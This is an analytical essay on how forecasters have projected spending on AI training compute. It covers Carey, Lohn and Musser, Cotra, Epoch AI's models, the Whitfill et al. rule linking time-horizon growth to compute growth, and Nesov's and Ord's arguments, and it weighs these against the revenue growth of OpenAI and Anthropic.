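Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the exercise with newer prices in *AI and Compute*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They measured training runs in petaflop/s-days, each equal to about 10²⁰ operations. A petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on chips rented from Google, assuming the chips always ran at their advertised maximum speed. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, which would have cost $1.65 million at that price. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was closer to the real cost, but kept the low price to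 avoid exaggerating how quickly costs would rise.

They then extended the 3.4-month doubling trend. By the end of 2021, the trend implied a training run of just over a million petaflop/s-days, costing more than $450 million. If it continued, the largest run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion US fusion laboratory, by October 2022, the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and US GDP by June 2026.

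These dates assume that the price of compute stays constant. Lohn and Musser had some reason for this, since cloud prices for AI chips hadn't fallen for several years. Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, offered only 5% more full-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor, although lower precision let Nvidia's newest chips train models two to three times faster than in 2017. Lohn and Musser also calculated that if compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost of the largest training run would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. Cheaper chips make so little difference because the compute used in the largest runs grows much faster than compute per dollar. When the first doubles every 3.4 months and the second every 24, costs still double about every four months.

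Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend even as much on one model as the Higgs search cost. They therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, though they set no fixed ceiling on spending. They suspected it had already broken, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* had made a stronger claim, that the trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The note counted less than one doubling in the largest runs from 2018 to 2021, when a 3.4-month doubling time would have produced more than ten.

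Lohn and Musser also estimated a ceiling based on chip supply. They put the number of AI chips reaching data centres at about 35 million a year, which was probably an overestimate. By December 2025, the trend would require every chip in use to work on a single model for three years. If the count was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year, to December 2026.

Their estimate for GPT-4 didn't depend on the trend, and it was much more accurate. They assumed the model would be 100 times larger than GPT-3 and used a scaling law to calculate that it would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, about twice what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 used. Extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives more than 80 times its actual compute.

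### Cotra's billion-dollar run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included spending in a much larger model. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI system, one with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. She estimated the compute this would take from several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. The date when that much compute would become affordable depended on the price of compute, the most that anyone would spend on one training run, and algorithmic progress. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra modelled each of these as a logistic curve and multiplied them together.

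Cotra's spending forecast had three stages. In the first, the cost of the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by 2025. The most expensive published run at the time, for the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million. Cotra guessed that unpublished runs had already cost $2 million to $8 million, so spending would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. She thought several companies were excited enough about AI to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that brought in little revenue.

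In the second stage, spending would double about every two years and reach $100 billion by 2040. Cotra derived this rate from what companies could raise. The page-by-page quotations in Hadshar set out the steps:

1. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Amazon and Facebook each had more than $50 billion.
2. Large technology companies were worth close to $1 trillion, about ten times their cash. They might borrow 10% to 50% of their value for a promising project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.
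3. If AI progress continued, these companies would grow, so one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a single project by 2040.
4. The whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes a doubling time of 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two.

In the third stage, spending would level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy and then grow with that economy, at about 3% a year. If spending kept doubling every two years from $1 billion, it would reach this ceiling in the early 2040s, based on Carey's figure of $200 billion for 1% of US GDP in 2018.

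Like Carey, Cotra based the 1% on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. But the forecasters disagreed about how much Apollo cost. Carey put NASA's peak spending at about 0.5% of GDP a year. Cotra put Apollo at 3.6% of one year's GDP, spread over four years, or 0.9% a year, and Lohn and Musser used 2.2% a year. The highest figure is about four times the lowest. Spending that doubles every 3.4 months grows that much in about seven months, while at Cotra's two-year doubling it takes more than four years. So the choice of ceiling matters more in a slow forecast like hers than in one that extends the 2018 trend.

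### The ceiling as a range

Carey, Lohn and Musser, and Cotra each used a single figure for the ceiling, or none. In 2023 Epoch AI instead used a probability distribution, in a model based on its Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require. The investment module starts with a $61 million training run in 2023, based on a tentative estimate for GPT-4. Spending then grows by 146% to 246% a year, which multiplies it by about 2.5 to 3.5. The ceiling is between 0.0137% and 1.46% of the world's economic output. Both ranges are 80% intervals, and the model draws new values for growth and the ceiling each time it runs.

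World output was about $117 trillion in the model's first year, so the ceiling ranges from $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, with a median of about $165 billion. It rises with the world economy, by about 1.9% a year in the central case.

Spending approaches the ceiling gradually. If *v* is what the growth rate alone would produce and *l* is the ceiling, the model uses

spending = *l* × (1 − e^(−*v*/*l*))

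When the uncapped trend *v* is a small fraction of the ceiling *l*, spending is almost equal to *v*. When *v* equals *l*, spending is 63% of the ceiling, and when *v* is three times *l*, it is 95%. With a ceiling of $165 billion, the uncapped trend would reach the ceiling between 2029 and 2032, depending on the growth rate.

Epoch AI originally assumed much slower growth, of 34% to 91% a year, based on the trend for the largest training runs. In October 2023 it switched to the trend for all significant runs in its data, because it considered that a sounder basis. The technical appendix still has the old rate. Under the earlier assumption, spending would have reached $165 billion between 2035 and 2050. Changing which training runs it included therefore made the projected date six to 18 years earlier.

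### How the forecasts have done

Developers rarely publish what their largest runs cost, so the last column of this table relies on estimates. The GPT-4 figure is the amortised cost estimated by Cottier and colleagues.

| Forecast | Starting cost | Growth per year | Ceiling | Date reached | Actual spending since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey (2018) | $10 million in 2018 | 5x to 8x | $20 billion for a company, $200 billion for the US government | 2022 to early 2023 for a company, mid-2023 to mid-2024 for the government | GPT-4 cost $40 million in 2023 |
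| Lohn and Musser (2022) | $450 million at the end of 2021 | 11.5x, at constant chip prices | None fixed, with US GDP as the outer limit | June 2026 | Their trend line implied about $9 billion in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out |
| Cotra (2020) | $1 billion in 2025 | 1.4x | 1% of US GDP | Early 2040s | $0.5 billion to $1.3 billion at the end of 2025, projecting from GPT-4 |
| Epoch AI (2023) | $61 million in 2023 | 2.5x to 3.5x | 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output | 2029 to 2032 at the median ceiling | Costs have grown 2.4x to 3.5x a year |

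Carey argued that nobody would spend these sums and that the 3.4-month doubling therefore had to end, as did Lohn and Musser. They were right, and OpenAI was wrong to expect it to last several more years. But the doubling ended long before spending reached the ceilings. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, less than a four-thousandth of what Carey thought a company could afford. A ceiling on spending gives the latest date at which a trend can end, and in this case it was a poor guide to the actual date.

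Lohn and Musser's forecast was also a poor guide to what came next. They expected that developers would have to rely less on growth in compute and more on better algorithms, and they advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on computing power. Developers did improve their algorithms, but they also kept multiplying training compute by about five each year. That was less than half the yearly growth factor OpenAI reported in 2018, but costs still rose steeply.

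Some forecasters used the ceiling to justify predictions that were much too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, and asked them how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment. Their median answer for 2024 was $35 million, and their answers for later dates implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years and reach about $300 million by 2050. Hadshar reports that one team cited Carey's post as evidence that spending couldn't keep rising at its recent pace. Other forecasters pointed out that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. GPT-4 passed the 2024 figure less than five months after the tournament closed. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* found that the superforecasters' range for spending growth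 didn't overlap with Epoch AI's.

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 looks much better. It falls within the range in the table, which comes from applying growth of 2.4x and 3.5x a year to GPT-4's $40 million. She had less success with earlier years, expecting a run of at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares the first figure with the $4.6 million for GPT-3, though an unpublished run could have cost several times more. In 2022, after technology shares fell sharply, Cotra said a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

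Her two-year doubling after 2025 may be too slow. If a run cost $1 billion in 2025 and costs kept growing 3.5x a year, the largest run would reach $100 billion in 2029, 11 years earlier than she forecast. At 2.4x a year, it would reach that cost in about 2030.

No training run is known to have come close to any of these ceilings, so they remain largely untested as limits on a single run. But Carey's figure for companies is now too low as a measure of what a company can afford. Anthropic spent nearly half that amount on compute in one quarter of 2026, and the industry's yearly capex is approaching 50 times Carey's figure. Carey based the ceiling on 2017 budgets, which have since grown. Ceilings defined as a share of GDP avoid some of this problem, although the right share is still a guess based on a few government projects.

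An error about software affected Cotra's forecast more than errors about spending did. In 2020 her median date for transformative AI was 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs with Epoch AI's later data and judges her close on both spending and the price of compute. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model, which had similar inputs, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

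## The view that progress slows in proportion when spending growth slows

The forecasts of 2018 to 2023 mainly tried to predict when rapid spending growth would end, which isn't enough to predict how much AI progress would slow afterwards. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) proposed that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a doubling of the horizon that used to take seven months takes 14.

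This is a strong claim, because better algorithms have accounted for a large share of past progress and might be expected to keep coming on a flat budget. Whitfill and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute.

### Deriving the rule

The derivation uses four quantities. *Y* is the time horizon at 50% reliability, and *C* is the compute that a developer uses to train a model. *E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. *A* is the multiplier for better algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. The horizon depends only on effective compute:

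Y = F(A × C)

At this stage *F* can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where "growth" means the yearly change in the natural logarithm. The factor γ is an elasticity. If training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same, the horizon rises by γ%.

For algorithmic progress, Whitfill and colleagues use a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

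dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much faster algorithms improve when researchers have more compute for experiments, and β sets how much harder the next improvement becomes as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms have been improving faster than the experiments can support, the bottom of that fraction outgrows the top, and progress slows. If they have been improving more slowly, it speeds up. The rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

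growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Algorithms can therefore improve at a steady rate only while experimental compute keeps growing. Now suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate, *g*, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Horizon growth still needn't be proportional to *g*, because γ could change as models get larger. To rule that out, Whitfill and colleagues turn to the historical record. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model could happen only if γ was constant too. A constant γ means that *F* is a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor at any scale. If the power law continues, we can read the forecast off past data:

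future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Time and spending explain past progress equally well, and the derivation doesn't solve this identification problem. It assumes that nothing improves merely because time passes. This assumption is based on Jones's model of research with compute as the only input, so the forecast's reliability depends on that choice of model.

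### A worked example

Suppose the horizon has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, while training compute grew 5x a year. The natural logarithms of 3.3 and 5 are 1.19 and 1.61, so the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is 0.74 on a log scale.

If spending growth then falls to 1.7x a year, the recent rate for hyperscaler capex, and price-performance keeps improving at 1.49x a year, compute grows 2.53x a year. The natural logarithm of 2.53 is 0.93, and multiplying that by 0.74 gives 0.69, which means a doubling about every 12 months. If spending is flat, compute grows 1.49x a year and the doubling time is about 28 months.

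| Spending growth per year | Compute growth per year | Horizon growth per year | Doubling time | Time from a work week to a work year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 5x | 3.3x | 7 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.7x | 2.5x | 2.0x | 12 months | 5.7 years |
| Flat | 1.49x | 1.3x | 28 months | 13 years |

The last column runs from tasks of 40 hours to tasks of 2,000.

These results depend heavily on the starting values. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses compute growth of 4.1x a year and attributes about 3.0x of it to investment, which leaves less than 1.4x for hardware. On those figures, the doubling time would be 32 months if spending were flat. Starting from the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, instead of the seven-month one, gives a doubling time of about 6 months when spending grows 1.7x and between 14 and 15 months when it is flat. The proportional slowdown is the same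 as with the seven-month start, but progress on a flat budget would be half as fast as the 2019 to 2025 trend.

The size of the slowdown also depends heavily on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving by about 3.5x a year. If algorithms kept improving at that pace regardless of budgets, flat spending would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about 12, instead of 28. The 3.5x estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2x to 37x.

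The 28-month figure would also apply only after a delay, because algorithmic progress slows gradually once budgets stop growing. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a few months while compute grows quickly, and leave the delay out of their forecasts. The adjustment is slower when spending is flat. If λ is 1, algorithms would still be improving at twice their eventual rate one year after spending stops growing, and at one and a half times that rate after two years.

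### The forecast from OpenAI's own plans

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the historical ratio from OpenAI alone, because it had the longest record of both compute and horizons. They took its spending from its non-profit's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, left out the cost of serving users, and converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how busy it kept them. Compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio is close to 1 rather than 0.74. This makes the slowdown milder, because compute growth would fall to 1.49x a year from only about 3.3x. With a flat budget, the horizon would double every 21 months.

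The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its future spending, reported in Efrati and Muppidi's *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem* (The Information, September 2025). On this projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. After 2030, it keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

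The delay is longer for the 80% horizon than for the 50% horizon because more doublings remain when the slowdown begins, and each then takes longer. In the worked example, each remaining doubling takes five months longer if spending grows 1.7x a year, and 21 months longer if spending is flat. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, it needs two more doublings than the 50% horizon to reach the same length. Those two doublings add ten months to the delay if spending grows 1.7x a year, and three and a half years if it is flat.

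Higher standards of reliability push the dates back further. METR pointed out in January 2026 that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and it completes 70-minute tasks half the time, it can do only one-minute tasks with 99% reliability. The task length at 99% reliability is then about six doublings behind the length at 50%, which adds two and a half years of delay in the milder case. Later work suggests that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

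The calendar dates now look too late, because the horizon has grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend. Even if the horizon doubled only every 28 months from the work-week tasks reported for September 2026, it would reach month-long tasks in 2031, two years before the date Whitfill and colleagues gave for a much milder slowdown.

OpenAI has also raised its plans several times. In 2025 it projected spending around $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, and The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers* reported a further $100 billion for spare capacity. According to The Decoder, a later revision put training costs alone at nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. That figure is more relevant to the forecast because it excludes the cost of serving users. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reported that the target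 for all compute rose from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in a July presentation. Between those dates, Quartz (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report of about $750 billion. These totals don't all count the same things, so the rise from $350 billion to $856 billion overstates how much the plans have grown.

Even the largest total, $856 billion, implies that spending growth will slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute bill has been tripling every year. If that continued from 2026 to 2030, the five-year total would be 121 times the 2026 bill. For the total to be $856 billion, the 2026 bill would have to be only $7 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter of that year.

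A more realistic starting point might be $36 billion, the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026 according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). From there, spending would have to grow about 1.6x a year to total $600 billion by 2030, and 1.8x to total $856 billion. Under the worked example's assumptions, those rates give doubling times of about 13 and 11 months. The extra $256 billion shortens the doubling time by less than two months because the rule depends on how fast spending grows rather than how large it is.

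### What two families of models show

The proportionality rule holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues looked for evidence of a constant γ in two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained several sizes of model with much the same methods, so comparing sizes within a family isolates the effect of more compute when algorithms stay fixed. The historical trend can't isolate that effect.

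They plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute for 30 points. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. They fitted a single slope to all the points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

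The points level off at the top end, the range that matters most for forecasting. One possible cause is that Meta trained every size of Llama, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same body of text, whereas developers of the models in METR's trend probably increased text and size together. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction accuracy, according to a published scaling law, and R-squared rose to 0.949.

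The estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. We can check the historical ratio by combining this with an outside estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β, which makes γ × (1 + λ/β) about 0.89. That is between the 0.74 of the worked example and the value near 1 from OpenAI's history. The agreement is encouraging but loose, given how rough each input is.

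Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two families and shows some levelling off. Because it holds algorithms fixed, it measures only how training compute affects the horizon. It doesn't address the most disputed part of the model, which is whether algorithms would improve more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments.

### When the assumptions fail

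If the levelling off is real, the forecast delay is longer. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that lets γ fall as compute rises, and it matched the data slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. In the forecast based on that curve, the compute slowdown delays week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. When returns diminish, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, so slower compute growth causes a longer delay. The straight-line forecast is therefore a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and an upper bound if they increase.

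The assumption that past growth was constant is weaker than it was in 2025, because the horizon has grown faster since 2024 while training compute seems to have stayed on its old trend. Either γ has risen or something besides compute has been improving the models. A forecaster could use the newer, higher ratio, or treat the recent years as a temporary burst and keep the old one. Which is right can't be determined from the model.

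*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) questions the constant rate, arguing that METR's data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. As evidence, it fits an S-shaped curve to horizons in minutes, whereas METR fits a line to their logarithms. The few most capable models dominate a fit in minutes, so an apparent plateau depends heavily on them. Horizons reported since the paper appeared in February 2026 have kept rising steeply.

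The main model leaves out research labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add OpenAI's staff, growing at 1.6x a year, and find that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes more difference when spending is flat. With their values and the growth rates of the worked example, the horizon would double about every 20 months rather than every 28, although a company on a frozen budget probably wouldn't keep hiring at that pace.

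By assumption, the model excludes AI systems that do research, which could matter more than extra staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats them as additional researchers. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerated without any growth in compute or human staff, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. Tadepalli's model leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments, which is the only constraint on algorithms in the first model. These two omissions are the main reason the forecasts differ.

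Training and experiments may not keep fixed shares of research compute either. If training runs have been taking a growing share, some of the horizon's past growth came from that shift, which can't continue indefinitely. Longer lead times for data centres could also slow the horizon's growth by delaying new compute even when the money is available.

### Nesov's estimate from the cost of hardware

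Vladimir Nesov reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without using time horizons. He compared the systems companies use to train their largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and he expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. Together they would run about 160 times as fast as the GPT-4 system, which is growth of 3.55x a year.

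Nesov then estimated the cost of training systems, including buildings and networking. A leading one cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and he put Abilene at $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of about 2.35x a year. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he doubted anyone could pay unless AI had become far more capable by then.

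Once spending stops growing, the only remaining growth comes from improvements in price-performance, which Nesov put at 1.4x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is between three and four times slower than 3.55x a year. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. If progress slows in proportion, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 26, close to the 28 in the worked example.

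One reader of the estimate pointed out that much of the price of a training system is Nvidia's profit, which competition could reduce. Nesov replied that removing all avoidable margin would cut costs by 60% at most. Since that could happen only once, it would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The same reader estimated growth from the supply side, with chip production rising 1.3x a year and chip efficiency 1.2x. Multiplied together, these rates make the slowdown slightly less than threefold. Nesov found this compatible with his figures if investment kept growing by about 10% a year, and moved the date from 2050 to 2045.

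Another objection is that flat spending could also slow progress in chips. Chip makers fund research from chip sales, and AI chips account for a growing share of those sales. If spending on AI chips levels off, the research budget may level off too, and price-performance would improve more slowly or stall. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but saw no clear sign that the recent surge in AI spending had driven progress in chips. The objection matters for every forecast that assumes growth of 1.49x or 1.4x a year on a flat budget. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if spending is flat and chips no longer improve, compute stops growing, and eventually the horizon does too.

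Nesov couldn't rule out this scenario but didn't particularly expect it. It requires that AI fall short of transformative commercial success by about 2029 and that reinforcement learning fail to create broad new abilities. He also expected spending to contract painfully in the early 2030s and then grow from a lower base, rather than flatten smoothly.

In this scenario, developers would also be running out of text. Nesov calculates that using a $140 billion system most efficiently could require 1,400 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models learn from). Developers might have only 100 trillion, so they would have to train on the same text 14 times. Each increase in compute would then add less than it does now.

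### Ord's case that compute will buy less

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that compute is becoming less productive for a different reason. Since 2024, developers have improved their models largely by giving them more reinforcement learning during training and more time to reason when people use them. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised scores on a mathematics test from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord calculates from the charts that compute for reinforcement learning would have to increase 10,000-fold to produce the same gain.

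Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training at first, because it started so small. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text), a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two use equal compute, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive, and after that the total rises nearly tenfold each time. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold while no more than doubling the cost of training. Another million-fold increase would make training about a million times as expensive.

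Developers can still get gains from longer reasoning, but they have to pay for it on every task instead of paying once for a better model.

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord thought that the contribution of greater compute to AI progress would roughly halve, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He expected only a little slowing in 2026, because developers could still increase reinforcement learning tenfold before it matched pre-training, and had enough compute for perhaps another tenfold increase after that. He also allowed that some new use of compute might take over, as reinforcement learning had when gains from pre-training weakened.

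In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, Ord's argument is about γ, the return on compute, while a spending slowdown reduces *g*. The two effects multiply, so if γ halved and spending growth fell to 1.7x a year, the horizon in the worked example would double every 24 months instead of every 12. A forecaster who accepts Ord's argument should expect slower progress even if investment stays on trend.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so the expense of long reasoning may not last. It also said that Ord had little data on reinforcement learning. The slopes come mostly from a few charts that OpenAI published with little information about the compute behind them, and other companies release even less. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a rough estimate based on one company's methods in 2024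 and 2025, and better training techniques could change it.

The horizon's rapid growth through 2026 is consistent with Ord's view, since he had said that METR's results might keep rising as developers spent more on reasoning. METR measures whether a model completes a task, largely without counting what the attempt costs. If Ord is right, the rising cost of completing the longest tasks should be visible before any slowdown in the horizon's growth.

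## The view that AI revenue will keep investment growing

Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's spending plan as given, but OpenAI has since raised it several times. People who expect revenue to keep funding AI think such increases will continue. In their view, companies base their budgets on what AI earns or what they expect it to earn, so any fixed spending path or ceiling will look too low once the next models sell well.

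### How revenue pays for more compute

On this view, more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the next models more capable. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It had also just signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new chips. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called this the company's largest compute commitment so far and said it was meant to keep pace with the company's growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*.

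Companies also commit revenue that they haven't earned yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $110 billion a year, nearly three times its current compute bill and more than its annual revenue run rate. Anthropic can pay this only if its revenue keeps growing or if investors and lenders cover the difference.

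How fast the loop runs depends on how much revenue extra compute brings in. Suppose a lab always spends the same share of its revenue on rented compute, and its revenue rises by ε% when its effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute grows through higher spending, better price-performance and better algorithms. Since spending grows as fast as revenue,

growth of revenue = ε × (growth of revenue + growth of price-performance + growth of algorithms)

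which gives

growth of revenue = ε/(1 − ε) × (growth of price-performance + growth of algorithms)

where growth again means the yearly change in the natural logarithm. If price-performance improves 1.49x a year and algorithms 2.5x, the last bracket is 1.32. With ε at one half, revenue and spending both grow 3.7x a year, close to the recent growth in training costs. With ε at one quarter, they grow only 1.55x a year.

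As long as ε is below 1, the loop amplifies progress in chips and algorithms but can't sustain growth without it. If both stopped improving, a lab that doubled its compute would less than double its revenue, and growth would stop. Spending can grow faster than revenue for a while if outside investors fund the difference, but compute then takes a rising share of revenue, and later investors have to be willing to keep funding it.

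### GATE and the $25 trillion optimum

The most detailed model of this loop is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. It simulates the world economy and calculates how much AI investment would be worthwhile, without setting a fixed ceiling on spending.

The model replaces actual investors with an imaginary planner, who divides the world's output each year between consumption, AI and other capital. The planner tries to maximise the total value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task.

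Investment first has to become effective compute. According to the technical paper on *GATE*, an Nvidia H100 costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3×10²² operations a year, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year. Better algorithms make operations more effective on all chips, including those already installed, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. The planner can pay for research into both, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Building quickly also raises costs, because suppliers charge more per unit of compute when demand exceeds their capacity. This adjustment cost gives the planner more reason to spread its investment over time.

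The planner then divides the compute between training and inference. More training lets AI do a wider range of tasks, and more inference lets it do more of the work it can already do. Longer reasoning during inference can partly make up for less training. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations gets up to 100 times the usual compute for each task. If a hundredfold increase in inference substitutes for a tenfold increase in training, the model can do whatever one trained with 10³¹ operations could. This substitution has limits, so harder tasks eventually require more training.

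Automation raises output because the economy can add AI workers much faster than human ones. The tasks that AI can't do still hold output back, since each task depends on the others. The parameter ρ sets how strongly, and its default value is −0.65. We can see the effect in a simple case where all tasks matter equally and AI supplies unlimited labour for those it can do:

| Share of tasks automated | Total labour input if workers move to the remaining tasks | If displaced workers stop working |
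|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1x | 1x |
| 30% | 2.5x | 1.7x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 2.9x |

Output rises by less than this until companies have built enough factories and other capital for the larger workforce. Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the world economy in GATE can grow more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The planner then reinvests part of the extra output in AI.

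With the model's default settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The industry's capex in 2026 is about one twenty-fifth of that investment. Potlogea and Ho explain the result mainly by the size of the potential gain. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of it. If an extra $25 trillion brought full automation forward by one year, and that year of automated work were worth even $40 trillion after running costs, the investment would pay for itself. The planner therefore spends heavily years before AI produces much.

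Potlogea and Ho doubt the figure and can't fully explain why the model's optimum is so far above actual investment. Having the planner count less of the wider benefits of research hardly changed the initial investment. When they also had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still many times the real amount. Future regulation or taxes might explain some of the gap, as might the cost of automating physical work. Investors may also see something important that the model gets wrong.

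When Epoch AI announced the GATE model, it called an immediate jump to 20% of world output unrealistic. It attributed the result to the assumption that software alone can do every job, when many jobs would also need robots. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, were startled by another default result, 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho also consider extremely unlikely.

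GATE's planner also counts every benefit to consumers, while an AI company counts only what it can charge for. If competition pushed prices down to cost, consumers could gain trillions while the labs earned little. GATE still gives a good reason to think that investment could rise far above today's level before AI has paid for itself, but it is weak evidence about how much money companies will raise, which depends more on their revenue.

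### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's August review of OpenAI and Anthropic. You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI, from a run rate of $4 billion in July 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*) to more than $65 billion a year later (Morningstar, *How Anthropic makes money*).

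| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| July (Anthropic) and August (OpenAI) 2025 | $4 billion | $13 billion |
| July (Anthropic) and August (OpenAI) 2026 | Over $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | About $50 billion |
| End of October (Anthropic) and November (OpenAI) 2026 | About $81 billion | $50 billion |

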